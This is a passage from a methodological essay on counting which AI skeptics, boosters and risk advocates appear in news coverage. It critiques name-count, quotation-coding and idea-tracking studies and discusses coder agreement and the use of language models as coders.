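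Its directory lists over a million sources, but only 3% of them have more than 1,000 stories in the archive. The team acknowledges that coverage leans toward the topics and regions that its own members and colleagues study. The full text is private because of copyright concerns, so reading a sample means visiting the outlets' own sites, where some stories may be behind paywalls. The team finished reprocessing the whole archive in September 2025, so a researcher who repeats the climate study's searches today may get different totals.

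GDELT's software extracts people's names from each article, so a count depends on how well it recognizes them. Its ten largest domains in 2023 included MSN and Yahoo News, which republish other outlets' stories, so duplicates are a serious concern. Klimin (2026) found in *ReGKG-2025* that GDELT's main article database is missing 1,665 consecutive 15-minute batches, from the evening of June 14, 2025 to the early hours of July 2. Klimin rebuilt 281,620 records from web archives, about 14% of the estimated volume, and warns against using them for exhaustive counts. In monthly totals, this gap will make every camp's coverage appear to drop in June. Each camp's share of coverage is more reliable, unless an event in those weeks put one camp in the news.

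Free archives can be bigger than paid ones. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable version of Common Crawl News, contains 507 million articles in English, compared with 118 million in Factiva. But some of the extra material is hardly news. El Ouadi and Beskow found over 92,000 pages from Nike in Common Crawl News, most of them product announcements and press releases. Factiva is useful for a name count because its publications are more clearly news, it goes back decades and it can filter out similar articles. LexisNexis also concentrates on large, formal news sources and is unlikely to include small rural outlets, according to *NELA-Local* (2022).

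Cost can decide the sampling frame. Dandurand and colleagues wanted to study 13 Canadian publications, but could only afford to acquire five.

All of these archives are weak on newsletters and podcasts, which may hurt skeptics such as Gary Marcus more than the other camps.

### The Reuters Institute's count of AI academics

The most thorough count of AI experts named in the news is now seven years old. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) examined which academics appear in news about AI. It followed the institute's 2018 study of British coverage.

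The study used Google Scholar, a free index of academic work, to find people who had an academic email address and described their field as AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks. It took the 150 most cited in the United Kingdom and the 150 most cited in the United States, and later dropped one British scholar whose data were unreliable. It then searched Factiva for variants of each name together with AI keywords, in 34 British and 80 American outlets, from September 1980 to September 2019. The search excluded business-only outlets and services that only distribute press releases, and used Factiva's filter to remove similar articles.

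| Group | UK scholars | UK mentions | UK citations | US scholars | US mentions | US citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned | 10 | 76.9% | 9.1% | 10 | 70.0% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited | 10 | 7.5% | 27.4% | 10 | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Employed in industry | 20 | 56.6% | 15.0% | 29 | 71.9% | 19.3% |
| Never mentioned | 92 | 0% | 54.7% | 84 | 0% | 52.1% |

In both countries, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the scholars received none. Across the two countries, the 16% of scholars with industry ties got 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. "Industry ties" means a clear paid job at a for-profit company, excluding involvement in a small start-up.

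Interviews with 17 British technology journalists help explain the concentration. One said that reporters, particularly in broadcasting, find someone who speaks well and stick with them for too long. A tabloid reporter described taking quotes from other outlets' articles and rewriting the rest. This can turn one interview into several articles that a filter for similar text may not flag as copies.

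### How much did an industry job matter?

Based on the table, scholars with industry jobs received about 8 times as many mentions per person as the others in Britain, and about 11 times as many in the United States. But the two groups might have differed in other ways, such as career length. To adjust for such differences, Brennen and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely. The simpler Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts roughly equals their average, which cannot be right when most people have no mentions and a few have hundreds.

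The model predicts that a scholar who works in industry will be mentioned 34.6 times as often in Britain, and 20.6 times as often in the United States, as a scholar outside industry with the same gender, number of citations, years of research and type of field (computer science or something else).

These estimates are much higher than the simple averages, and career length may be part of the reason. In the model, each additional year of research raised expected mentions by 7% or 8%, so ten more years roughly doubled them. If the scholars in industry had shorter careers on average, the simple averages would understate their advantage.

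The estimates are also very imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 11 to 108 times for Britain and 9 to 48 times for the United States. Because these ranges overlap so much, the study is not good evidence that an industry job mattered more in Britain, but it supports the general finding that scholars in industry received many times more coverage.

The study found no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions. This is weaker evidence of no relation than it may seem, because the study reported the effect of a single additional citation, rounded to a multiplier of 1.00. A true multiplier of 1.00001 would round to the same number, yet 100,000 additional citations would multiply expected mentions by 2.7. The British result was also close to significant (p = 0.06, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Everyone in the sample was among the most cited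 people in the field, so the study cannot show whether reporters prefer well-known researchers to obscure ones. It does show that researchers at the very top of the citation ranking got little coverage.

Industry jobs may lead to coverage, since large companies have press offices. One journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But Brennen and colleagues point out that fame may also lead to industry jobs, because technology companies were hiring prominent academics and offering some of them dual positions. The data can't separate these explanations because they record where people worked in 2019 but count coverage going back to 1980. If a professor became famous in 2010 and joined Google in 2018, articles from before the move would still count as coverage of an industry scholar. A better test would record the date of each hire and compare coverage before and after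 it with that of similar colleagues who stayed at their universities.

Some of the people classed as academics may have been in the news mainly as executives. Anyone with an academic email address on their profile qualified, including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. An article about DeepMind's latest product would have counted as coverage of an academic if it named him.

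Readers also cannot convert the results into shares for boosters, skeptics and risk advocates, because the authors did not record opinions, and a scholar on a company's payroll might promote AI or warn about it. The count stops three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is best read as a historical record.

### The Canadian count

Dandurand and colleagues, working on an international project called Shaping AI, collected 7,244 articles that five Canadian publications had run between 2012 and 2021, and used software to pick out the names. This method doesn't require a list chosen in advance, so it can find people whom nobody thought to include. It can also pick up fictional characters, such as the Terminator, which had 79 mentions.

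| Person | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 190 | 117 |
| Stephen Hawking | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau, McGill University and Facebook | 48 | 30 |
| Yann LeCun | 24 | 15 |
| Yves Gingras, historian of science | 8 | 7 |

Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) wrote in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, an English summary, that only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often than the leading AI researchers. They described these researchers as advocates for developing and deploying AI, and said that few critical voices appeared in the coverage. Hawking was the most cited critic, and no academic who specializes in criticizing AI had more than 40 mentions.

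"Critical" is a broader category than "skeptic". Hawking had warned that AI could end the human race, which makes him a risk advocate. Gingras comes closest to a skeptic. A journalist the team interviewed summarized his view as saying that everyone, including the media, had been fooled. Gingras appeared in seven articles, while Bengio appeared in 344. The gap is striking, but Gingras is only one person, and Bengio was a local celebrity in Montreal, where two of the five publications are based.

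Bengio's share of AI coverage depends heavily on which articles are counted. The report cites an earlier study in which he appeared in 93% of all AI articles in *La Presse*. The team found him in 344 articles across all five publications. Even if all of these had come from *La Presse*, they would make up only 15% of the 2,295 articles the team collected from that newspaper. The earlier study must have used a very different selection of articles.

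The researchers' description of Bengio and Hinton is also out of date. Both later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and a critic quoted by The Logic, a Canadian business news site, says they are the main people behind a negative story about AI. The five AI researchers and entrepreneurs have 88% of the table's combined article counts. Without Bengio, they have 73%. Under today's labels, risk advocates (Bengio, Hinton and Hawking) have 86% of the same counts, but that figure is misleading because it treats a decade of mostly favorable coverage of AI as warnings about catastrophe.

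Nobody seems to have published a name count from 2025 or 2026 that compares skeptics with the other camps. The closest is a table in *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and creative work, which ranks the public figures who appear in at least three of its articles. Sam Altman leads with 32, followed by Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, with 30. Zuckerberg has 12 and Hassabis has 4. Marcus, Emily Bender, Hinton and Bengio are missing from the table, and the opponents of AI whom the study highlights are from the film industry, such as the director James Cameron. Skeptics and risk advocates may still have been visible in other coverage in 2026, since journalists writing about music and film have little reason to quote them.

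### When one name swamps a camp

Brennen and colleagues excluded Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions in their British sample, as an extreme case because he had died 65 years earlier. They kept other dead scholars. Excluding Turing was sensible, but it increased industry scholars' share of the British mentions.

Musk is difficult to count in today's camps because he fits two of them and because many articles about him are about cars, rockets or politics. Those articles often contain the word "AI", so a keyword filter will not remove them.

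Suppose that in one month boosters other than Musk appear in 600 articles, risk advocates other than Musk in 300, and skeptics in 100. Musk appears in 1,000. A researcher reads 100 of the articles that mention Musk and finds that only 15 report anything he said or did about AI, which suggests that about 150 of the 1,000 are relevant. For simplicity, no article in this example names people from two camps.

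| Treatment of Musk (invented data) | Boosters | Risk advocates | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 articles, as a risk advocate | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| All 1,000 articles, as a booster | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 150 relevant articles, as a risk advocate | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| 150 relevant articles, as a booster | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| Left out | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Risk advocates lead only when the researcher gives them all of Musk's coverage, including the articles about rockets. When the count is limited to relevant articles, boosters lead whichever camp he is assigned to. The estimate of 150 relevant articles is rough, because a sample of 100 articles leaves a margin of error of about 70. But even with 220 relevant articles, all assigned to risk advocates, boosters would still lead by 49% to 43%.

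Leaving Musk out doubles the skeptics' share from 5% to 10%, although their coverage is unchanged. A skeptic who wants to show that skeptics are neglected would therefore prefer to include him. But excluding him entirely goes too far, because his statements about AI reach readers.

The same check should apply to the most-covered person in every camp. Many articles that name Jensen Huang, for instance, are about Nvidia's share price or export rules for its chips. If the researcher removes irrelevant articles for Musk but keeps them for Huang, part of the boosters' lead will come from the uneven filtering.

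## Sampling articles and recording who speaks

A name search finds only people who are already on the researcher's list. Researchers can instead collect articles about AI and record everyone quoted in them. This method finds speakers nobody would have thought to list, such as teachers, novelists and owners of small software firms, and provides the total needed to calculate a share of voice. It also suits old coverage, because a list of today's names is little help there. *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024*, for example, covers 75 years of reporting in five newspapers.

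The Canadian team also worked without a list, but it counted mentions rather than quotations. Recording quotations takes longer because someone has to read each passage and decide whether the person speaks in it.

A random sample keeps the work manageable. If 1,000 articles quote two people each and 5% of those speakers are skeptics, the researcher will find about 100 skeptics, with a margin of error of about one percentage point on the 5%. The true margin is slightly larger, because reporters choose the speakers in an article together. This sample is large enough to compare camps, but a name search is still better for ranking individual skeptics, because most of them would turn up in the sample only once or twice.

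### How the German study worked

The best-documented example is *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT*, in which Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied ten German newspapers and magazines, from the tabloid *BILD* and the weekly *Der Spiegel* to regional papers such as the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*. They covered the period from November 1, 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, to April 1, 2024. They looked for articles about AI that generates text and left out those that dealt only with robots, image generators or AI in general.

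They drafted 20 search strings and tested the six most promising. They read everything that nine of the titles had published on three days with big AI news and marked the relevant articles by hand. They used these to calculate each string's recall (the share of relevant articles it finds) and precision (the share of its results that are relevant). All six strings had perfect recall on those days. When they added two more days, one near each end of the period, the recall of one of the two finalists fell to 91%. The other still found every relevant article, although only 64% of its results were relevant. They chose it because they could delete irrelevant articles later but couldn't recover articles the search had missed.

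The paper's main text prints a different search string from the one its appendix describes as the winner. The printed version lacks the word "Chatbot" and returns 2,771 articles instead of 2,974. It did about as well in the three-day test, so the mix-up probably matters little.

Removing duplicates and irrelevant articles by hand left 905, less than a third of what the search had returned. That share is well below the 64% precision from the test. Duplicates explain some of the difference, and the choice of days may explain more of it, since a search for AI terms will look more precise on a day when AI is in the news.

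Name-recognition software then marked 10,422 names in the 905 articles. In an earlier validation, the software had scored about 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The authors discarded names that did not belong to people, such as those of companies and AI models, along with people whom the article neither quoted nor paraphrased. The count therefore leaves out unnamed speakers, such as "experts" or "civil society groups" that an article describes as worried.

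In the last step, one coder coded each quoted person by hand, recording nine things, including gender, country, the part of society they came from, and whether they said anything about LLMs. The coder could also give an expert status to those who did. The coding took twelve days in June 2024.

### What an agreement of 0.64 means

To check the coding, a second person coded some of the same material. The authors measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like Cohen's kappa:

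α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers usually want values of at least 0.8, and those in the German study ranged from 0.64 to 1. The value for expert status also fell short, and the authors call their conclusions about it tentative.

The alpha of 0.64 is for the question of whether a person said anything about LLMs. It may make the coding look less reliable than it is, because nearly everyone falls into one category. Suppose that, of the 81 cases in the test, both coders say yes to 73 and no to four, and disagree about the other four. They agree on 95% of the cases, but alpha is only 0.64, because most of that agreement could be due to chance. If the answers had been split evenly between yes and no, the same alpha would mean agreement on only about 66 of the 81.

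Lüders and colleagues say they did not analyze this variable on its own because of the low value. But it still determines who is counted in the results, since their totals include only people who made at least one statement about LLMs. Under the codebook, coders also answer yes in doubtful cases, such as when someone in the tourism industry says that AI will change their working life without saying how. A stricter rule would have produced a smaller total, probably with fewer businesspeople who merely use AI.

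### Whom the German newspapers quoted

The final data contain 1,247 speaker appearances in 689 articles. An appearance is one person in one article, so somebody quoted in ten articles counts ten times. People from business made 375 appearances (30.07%) and people from science made 372 (29.83%). Politics accounted for 12%, and education and culture for about 6% each.

Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32 times, together only 5% of all appearances. The 145 people who appeared more than once made up 17% of the individuals. This implies that there were about 850 individuals, that about 700 of them appeared once, and that the 145 had a little over 40% of the appearances. Appearances were far more concentrated in the Reuters Institute's count of academics, but that count covered only people on a fixed list. Much of the German coverage went to people whom such a list would have missed.

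The authors also classed the speaker as an expert in 59% of the appearances and divided most of these into three types of expertise.

| Type of expertise | What the person knows | Appearances | Share of expert appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical ("performative") | How to build AI applications | 301 | 41% |
| Moral | How to judge AI's consequences or its place in society | 182 | 25% |
| Scientific ("epistemic") | How the technology works, from independent research | 150 | 20% |

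About 80% of the practical experts came from companies, and nearly all the scientific ones were scientists. The moral experts were a mixed group. Only half were scientists, and the others included the novelist John Grisham and Ramona Pop, who heads a federation of consumer organizations. (They became "evaluating" experts when Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) published the study in a journal, as *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence*.)

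Business and science sources appeared equally often, but people who build AI got twice as much space as independent researchers who study how it works. The second finding is more useful for judging whether the newspapers checked companies' claims, though it depends on the less reliable variable.

The tie between business and science is fragile too. The codebook counts people who only do research at a company, such as those at Google DeepMind, as scientists. It also counts software developers and "AI experts" whose employer is unknown as scientists. These people were marked as tied to particular interests, but they are still included in the 29.83%. If just 20 of them were counted under business instead, business would lead science by 32% to 28%.

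The mix of speakers also changed over time. In the first months, most speakers were people who used ChatGPT or had to deal with its effects, such as teachers. In April 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, practical experts rose to 35% of speakers and moral experts to 18%. In August 2023, businesspeople made up 51%, but that month had only about 53 speakers. Sampling only August would have made business appear to dominate the German debate.

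### Three other counts

*An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study for the Reuters Institute, covered eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets in Britain. Industry was the largest group of sources but supplied only 33% of them, while academia supplied 17%. The articles' subjects support the study's title better, since nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives.

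People often misquote the 33% figure for industry sources as a share of articles. The study's press release, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that a third of *articles* were based on industry sources. The two percentages can differ widely. If each of 100 articles quotes an executive, a professor and a politician, industry has 33% of the sources but appears in every article. The follow-up by Brennen and colleagues gives the figure as a share of "unique sources", as does Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, so that is the version to cite.

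The highest figure for industry comes from *The New York Times*. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), a summary written for the website Tech Policy Press, covers a sample of the newspaper's articles from January through March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, as did 61% of those mentioned. For civil society, the summary gives "only 3.5%, respectively," which leaves out one of the two figures. The web page for Barakat's original report, *Selective Perspectives*, gives both: civil society organizations supplied 6% of the people quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned. Comparing the summary's 3.5% with the 67% would therefore mix people mentioned with people quoted, and make civil society look about half as visible as it was.

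Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that focuses on the politics of technology and wants reporters to use a wider range of sources. CARMA, which produced the most recent count, has a different interest because it sells media measurement. In its report, it also advises public relations departments on how to talk about AI.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for CARMA, evaluated 6,006 articles published from January to June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and territories. That is an average of 12 articles per outlet, so they must be a small selection of what those outlets wrote about AI. The report does not explain how CARMA selected the articles, and it has no codebook or figures for agreement between coders.

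The report's summary says that chief executives "accounted for almost half of all commentator voices", but its chart shows 30% for chief executives and 25% for other senior executives, followed by regulators (22%) and academics (14%). Neither 30% nor the combined 55% is almost half. The chart is the safer source because its eight groups add up to 100%.

In another of CARMA's charts, Musk has 30% of the "leading voices", Altman 28%, Amodei 17% and Huang 10%. The ten people's shares also add up to 100%, so Musk has 30% of the attention given to these ten chief executives and a much smaller share of the attention given to all commentators. Comparing his 30% with his 2.65% in Germany therefore doesn't show that he became eleven times as prominent.

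| Study | Coverage | What it counted | Business or industry | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, Nov. 2022–Apr. 2024 | People quoted, once per article | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | *The New York Times*, Jan.–Mar. 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |
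| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, Jan.–June 2026 | "Commentators" | 55% | 14% |

### Why the figures differ

The table shows business with a third of the voices in 2018 and more than half in 2026, but the studies are too different for these figures to show a trend.

The largest gap is between Germany and *The New York Times*, and differences in definition do not explain it. The German category is broader, because it includes every kind of company, while Barakat counted only commercial technology. In the summer of 2023, more than half of the German businesspeople spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it. Over the whole period, the practical experts from companies, who come closest to Barakat's category, made only 19% of the appearances. Adding every other practical expert, in case they were company researchers whom the coder had filed under science, raises this to 24%, still far below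 the 67% in *The New York Times*.

The remaining differences are the country, the newspaper and the period. The leading AI companies are American, so their executives are domestic business figures for *The New York Times*. For a paper in Stuttgart they are foreign, and a professor at a nearby university is easier to reach. Barakat's sample also covers only three months, and the German figures for August 2023 show how far a short period can differ from the average.

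An article's topic also affects whom it quotes. An article about pupils who use ChatGPT for homework will quote a teacher, and an article about a new phone will quote the company that makes it. Barakat's sample included a report on a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that studies online hate, and AI can hardly have been its main subject. The period CARMA covered included the war with Iran, disputes over chip exports and Anthropic's clashes with the US government, which is probably why regulators have a 22% share.

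Counting people instead of appearances can change which group comes first. The German study counted Musk and Altman 65 times between them. If it had counted each of them once, business would have fallen to 26% and science would have led with 31%. The result of a full recount is hard to predict, because other people who appeared repeatedly would also count for less. The British study's term "unique sources" suggests that it counted each source once, which would hold down the share of any group with a few very famous members.

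By comparison, the choice between quotations and mentions made little difference in *The New York Times*, where the industry's share was 67% of quotations and 61% of mentions. People outside the industry were more likely to be mentioned without being quoted in this sample, which is surprising because people often assume that reporters write about executives and interview everyone else. The exception was civil society, whose share was also higher for quotations than for mentions.

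The choice between counting mentions and counting quotes can matter much more for a single celebrity. In the British study, 12% of articles mentioned Musk, while the German newspapers quoted him on LLMs in fewer than 4% of theirs. The countries, years and topics differ, but many of the British articles probably mentioned Musk without quoting him.

### An employer is not a camp

None of these four studies can show how visible skeptics, boosters or risk advocates are, because they sorted people mainly by where they worked, which is a poor guide to opinions about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a risk advocate, Emily Bender, a skeptic, and Yann LeCun, who fits two camps, have all been professors, so a count of "academics" would group them together.

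All ten leading voices in CARMA's chart are chief executives of companies that develop or sell AI, so classifying them by employer makes them all boosters. But Musk, Altman and Amodei, who have 75% of the coverage in the chart, have all warned of catastrophe or joined calls for a slowdown. Classifying them by what they have said about danger would assign three-quarters of the coverage to risk advocates. Neither method captures what readers saw, since many of the articles about Altman must have been about fundraising and partnerships.

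Chief executives outside the AI industry are even harder to classify. Sanchis found that 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI was about layoffs, including coverage of banks such as HSBC and Barclays. A bank's chief executive who says AI will replace some staff may have no view on whether the technology is overhyped or dangerous.

The German types of expertise also depend mostly on jobs, although they look closer to opinions. The codebook counts the heads of software companies as developers of LLMs unless the article makes clear that they are purely managers. So if Altman warned a German newspaper about extinction, the coder would record his expertise as practical. Moral expertise could include both a philosopher who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone and a psychologist who thinks chatbots understand nothing.

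Skeptics may be especially hard to find in such data. The German codebook puts bloggers and most nonfiction authors under culture, together with actors and novelists, while a scientist who has written a popular book stays under science. A newsletter writer and a professor who make the same argument would therefore be placed in different groups. The coder also drops journalists who appear only as the author of an article, so a skeptical columnist who is never quoted is not counted.

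People also change employers. Heidy Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. The AI Now Institute's *AI race with China risks 'a race to the bottom', expert warns* collects her press coverage. In early September 2026, she argued in a podcast that military AI is far less reliable than its marketing suggests, which is a skeptic's argument. A day later, *The New York Times* cited her view that AI companies often ignore the safety practices of other industries, which people in several camps might share. A coder could not have predicted these arguments from either her present employer or her former one.

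### Recoding the speakers by camp

A researcher with this kind of data should keep the employer column and add new ones. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) treated people's occupations and their attitudes to ChatGPT as separate variables, which let them examine why the discussion had become more critical. They found that this was mainly because new, more skeptical people had joined, and that early adopters had mostly not changed their minds. In news coverage, the same design could show whether skeptics became more prominent because reporters interviewed different people or because the usual sources said different things.

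The new columns can hold answers to the same three questions as the list of names, on capability, danger and commercial stake. The coder should answer the first two twice, once from what the person says in the article and once from the person's known public position. When Altman announces a new product, he is coded as a booster based on the article, while his known position also includes his warnings of catastrophe. The article-based answers better measure what readers saw. The position-based answers show whom reporters call, and only they can be compared with a search for names.

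Coding whole articles is quicker, but it measures an article's overall treatment of AI rather than who speaks in it. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, 2026) examined how 208 articles in three leading American newspapers framed AI in the year before the rise of generative AI. If an article hyped a product but quoted a skeptic in its last paragraph, a single code for the whole article would not record the skeptic.

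Most speakers will not belong to any camp. A teacher who describes marking essays written by ChatGPT or a lawyer who explains a copyright case has not called AI overhyped, wonderful or catastrophic. The codebook needs a "no position" option, and the researcher should report how often coders used it. If 80% of speakers take no position and 5% are skeptics, then skeptics are 5% of all speakers but 25% of those who take a position, and people on different sides will quote different figures.

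It also needs rules for people who criticize AI without belonging to either critical camp. Someone who warns about biased hiring software is not a risk advocate, because bias is not a catastrophe in the sense used here. They count as a skeptic only if they also say that the software works less well than its makers claim. Coders should go by the person's statements, not the reporter's label, because Barakat found that *The New York Times* typically presented experts from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they claimed.

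Someone could try this on the German data, which is online. The easiest start would be to look up the public positions of the 145 people who appeared more than once, which would cover a little over 40% of the appearances. But these are the famous people, including Musk and Altman, so their positions would be a poor guide to the others'. Looking up a random sample of the 700 or so people who appeared once would show what the others think.

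The agreement test has to be larger than the German one. If skeptics are 5% of the speakers, a random test of 81 cases will contain about four of them, which is too few to judge whether two coders can recognize skeptics. The researcher should add cases until the test includes perhaps 50 people from each camp, and report the agreement for each camp as well as overall.

### Using a language model as a coder

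People take a long time to read thousands of quotations, but a language model can now do it in an afternoon. The model gets the same codebook as the human coders, the full article and one speaker's name, and answers each question in the codebook. It should also copy out the sentence it based each answer on, so that a simple program can check that the sentence is in the article and a person can quickly check whether it supports the label.

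Researchers still need to test the model against human coders, and overall accuracy is a poor measure when one camp is small. In this invented example, a model has classified 10,000 speakers, of whom 1,000 are really skeptics.

| Invented data | Model says skeptic | Model says not a skeptic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a skeptic | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not a skeptic | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
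| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 94.5% of the speakers correctly and identifies 90% of the skeptics. But it labels 13.5% of all speakers as skeptics when the true share is 10%, and a third of the people it labels as skeptics are not. The 450 people wrongly labeled as skeptics are only 5% of the non-skeptics, but they outnumber the 100 skeptics the model missed because non-skeptics are a much larger group.

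If the researcher knows the error rates, a formula can correct the share:

corrected share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of skeptics found − false alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, which is the true share. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the error rates by checking a sample, and small samples give estimates that are too imprecise. If people check 200 random speakers, they will find about nine false alarms among the 180 who are not skeptics. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, and the corrected share anywhere from about 5% to 12%.

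It is often easier to have people check everyone the model puts in the small camp. In the example, they would check the 1,350 speakers the model labeled as skeptics and remove the 450 it mislabeled. They would then check a sample of the other 8,650 to estimate how many skeptics the model had missed. This takes much less work than coding all 10,000 by hand.

The human coders have to agree with each other before a model can be tested against them. If two people who have studied the codebook agree on only 85% of cases, a model that agrees with one of them equally often is doing as well as a person could, and the codebook is at fault. The researcher should also test the model on cases that weren't used to improve its instructions, since any instructions will look good on the examples used to improve them.

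Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the people in question, so they are more likely than a hired student to bring in information from outside the article. Asked what Gary Marcus says in an article, a model may answer from its training data about him, even if in this article he is praising a mathematical proof. To test for this, the researcher can replace the names and employers with "Person A" and "Company B" in some of the articles and see whether the answers change. For the position-based answer, this background information is useful but may be out of date, so each answer needs a dated source.

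There is also a conflict of interest, because the best-known models come from companies run by Altman, Amodei and Musk, who are among the people to classify. This doesn't mean the models are biased toward their makers, but critics will raise the possibility. The researcher can answer them by running the same articles through models from several companies and publishing the cases where the results differ. At least one should be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, because companies change and withdraw their other models, making the count impossible to repeat.

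## Tracking ideas instead of people

A camp's ideas can reach the public through people outside it. A fund manager who calls AI shares a bubble is repeating part of the skeptics' case, even if the article quotes no skeptic. When Dario Amodei warns of catastrophe, readers hear the risk advocates' main claim from an industry executive.

Journalists also make these points themselves. Vicsek and two colleagues found 52 articles, published in three leading American newspapers in the year before ChatGPT, that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion. About 11 of the 52 still focused mainly on AI's drawbacks, because the reporters added the criticism. Someone counting quotations would have found no critics in those articles.

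Counts of people and counts of ideas can differ widely. Suppose that 200 articles in a month include doubts about whether AI is worth the money, but only 30 quote a known skeptic. Skeptics who feel ignored and boosters who are tired of negativity can both find support in that coverage, the skeptics by citing the 30 articles and the boosters by citing the 200.

### Three ways to count an idea

Searching for keywords takes the least work and is the easiest method to repeat, but words have several meanings. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) cites a news article containing both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threat was government action against universities, and the article mentioned AI only because MIT had referred to the technology's "beneficial use".

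"Bubble" is a poor keyword for skepticism because it usually refers to share prices. An investor can believe that AI companies are overpriced and still think their products are excellent. A search for the word will also return articles about "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already believe. "Existential" has a similar problem, since a reporter may call AI an existential threat to publishers or software firms.

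A keyword search also counts articles whether or not the writer agrees with the idea. Gary Marcus's essay "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans" would count as an article about extinction. Including it is correct when measuring how often readers come across the idea, but not how often someone supports it. A researcher can measure both by recording whether each article supports the idea, rejects it or just reports it.

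People who read the articles can make that distinction. In hand coding, they answer fixed questions about each article's frame, the angle from which it presents its subject, such as AI as a cost or a benefit. The main weakness is the small sample. If 2% of articles mention extinction, a sample of 208 will contain about four, and another sample could easily contain one or eight.

A language model can classify every article, but the result may depend on which model the researcher picks. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the moral of each news article and for keywords summarizing it. Their published coefficients imply that Gemini found a cautionary moral in about 67% of the North American articles and GPT-4o in 49%. This gap of 18 percentage points is larger than the 15-point gap they found between North America and the other regions.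 Gemini was also the less reliable model. Human raters judged 82% of its keywords at least moderately relevant, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's.

All three methods need a list of ideas to look for. Topic modeling software can suggest a list by grouping texts that use similar language. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used topic modeling on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and also interviewed AI professionals. One of the main debates they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. The two sides of that debate don't correspond to the camps, because people want a slowdown for different reasons.

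Topics are too loose for counting the articles about an idea. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* kept a topic if at least 5 of its 20 most typical articles linked AI to a harm, so up to three-quarters of even those articles could be about something else.

### How often the news mentions extinction

The best available figure comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used the GDELT database to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that matched a list of AI keywords, and kept those from national news outlets with a political bias rating. They obtained the text of 42,853 articles in 27 countries, about a quarter of those eligible. The rest were unavailable, mainly because of paywalls and dead links.

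GPT-4o then summarized every harm or risk of AI that an article reported, finding 47,731 in 16,312 articles. Two authors sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, with almost perfect agreement (an alpha of 0.97), and GPT-4o sorted the rest. Existential risk, defined as human extinction or the collapse of civilization, appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6%.

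The 7.24% is a share of the articles that report harms, but people could easily mistake it for a share of all AI news. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the full set of 42,853. The search terms were so broad that even the full set is not quite "AI news".

The model probably overcounted. When Allaham and colleagues tested it on the hand-sorted summaries, it found 95% of the existential risks, but only 75% of its existential labels were correct, so it applied the label about 48 times instead of 38. If the same error holds for whole articles, the 7.24% should be nearer 6%.

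The instructions may have been faulty too. In the published prompt, the definition of "existential threats" covers unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, and it matches another category's definition almost word for word. Either the published prompt is not the one that was used, or GPT-4o ignored the definition and relied on the label, which would explain why it still did fairly well.

Extinction was a somewhat more common theme in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%), and in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% each) than in North America (6.7%). The highest figure, 23.1% for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, is not reliable. The paper describes such outlets as only marginally present there, and its percentages would fit three articles out of 13.

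Extinction appeared even less often in earlier coverage. Vicsek and colleagues found it in only "a few" of the 208 articles they studied from July 2021 to June 2022, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent.

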